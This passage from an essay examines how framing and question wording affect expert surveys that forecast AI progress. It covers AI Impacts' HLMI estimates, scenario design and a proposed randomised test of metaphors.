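The same critic also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes noticeable progress, and the critic would have made the lowest option one in which AI largely stagnates. Under the "best match" rule, experts who expect stagnation can still choose "slow", but they are then counted together with those who expect steady improvement, so the results don't show how many expect stagnation.

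The options may also influence the answers, because experts can infer from them what range the institute considers plausible, much as a listener can infer something from a speaker's choice between "half full" and "half empty". If the options had been stagnation, slow progress and moderate progress, some experts would probably have shifted their probabilities towards less progress. The dispute doesn't test this prediction, since it concerned only one version of the question. The institute could test it by giving different sets of scenarios to random halves of the panel.

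### Whether expertise protects against framing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, and the AI Impacts results support this. Researchers who publish at the leading conferences gave estimates of the time until HLMI that differed by a factor of two depending on the form of the answer. Question wording can affect even people who know about AI, just as it affected the physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's research despite their medical training.

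These results don't show whether question wording affects experts less than other people. The factor of two among AI researchers and the factor of nearly a million among college graduates come from different questions, and a date for HLMI has much less room to vary than the probability of an unlikely event. To test this, researchers would have to give experts and non-experts the same randomised questions and compare the effect sizes.

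The respondents may also have the wrong kind of expertise, since training neural networks gives them knowledge of what current systems can do but little practice in assigning probabilities to events decades away. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 survey said that they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The rest may have formed an estimate while answering, which is likely to depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

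In the study by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent. This difference is a reason to test the effect of wording on each group separately, though it doesn't show which group responds less to wording.

Experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 per cent. Experts have no settled opinion for question wording to distort, and much of what the surveys measure is uncertainty.

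A metaphor may shift uncertain beliefs more easily than firm ones, but that is an inference. The figures of 17 and 34 years came from changing what respondents had to write down, and someone can answer two forms of a question inconsistently without changing her view of how AI develops. A metaphor such as "AI is in its infancy" would have to change that view. If experts need metaphors less than the public does, their answers could depend on the form of a question but not on whether it uses the word "grew".

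AI Impacts could easily test this, because it already divides its respondents at random. Half could read a sentence about abilities that have "emerged" before the HLMI question, and the other half a sentence about abilities that engineers have "built". If as many people answered the question as in 2023, each half would have 857 respondents. That would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, slightly more than the average effect of metaphors in political messages.
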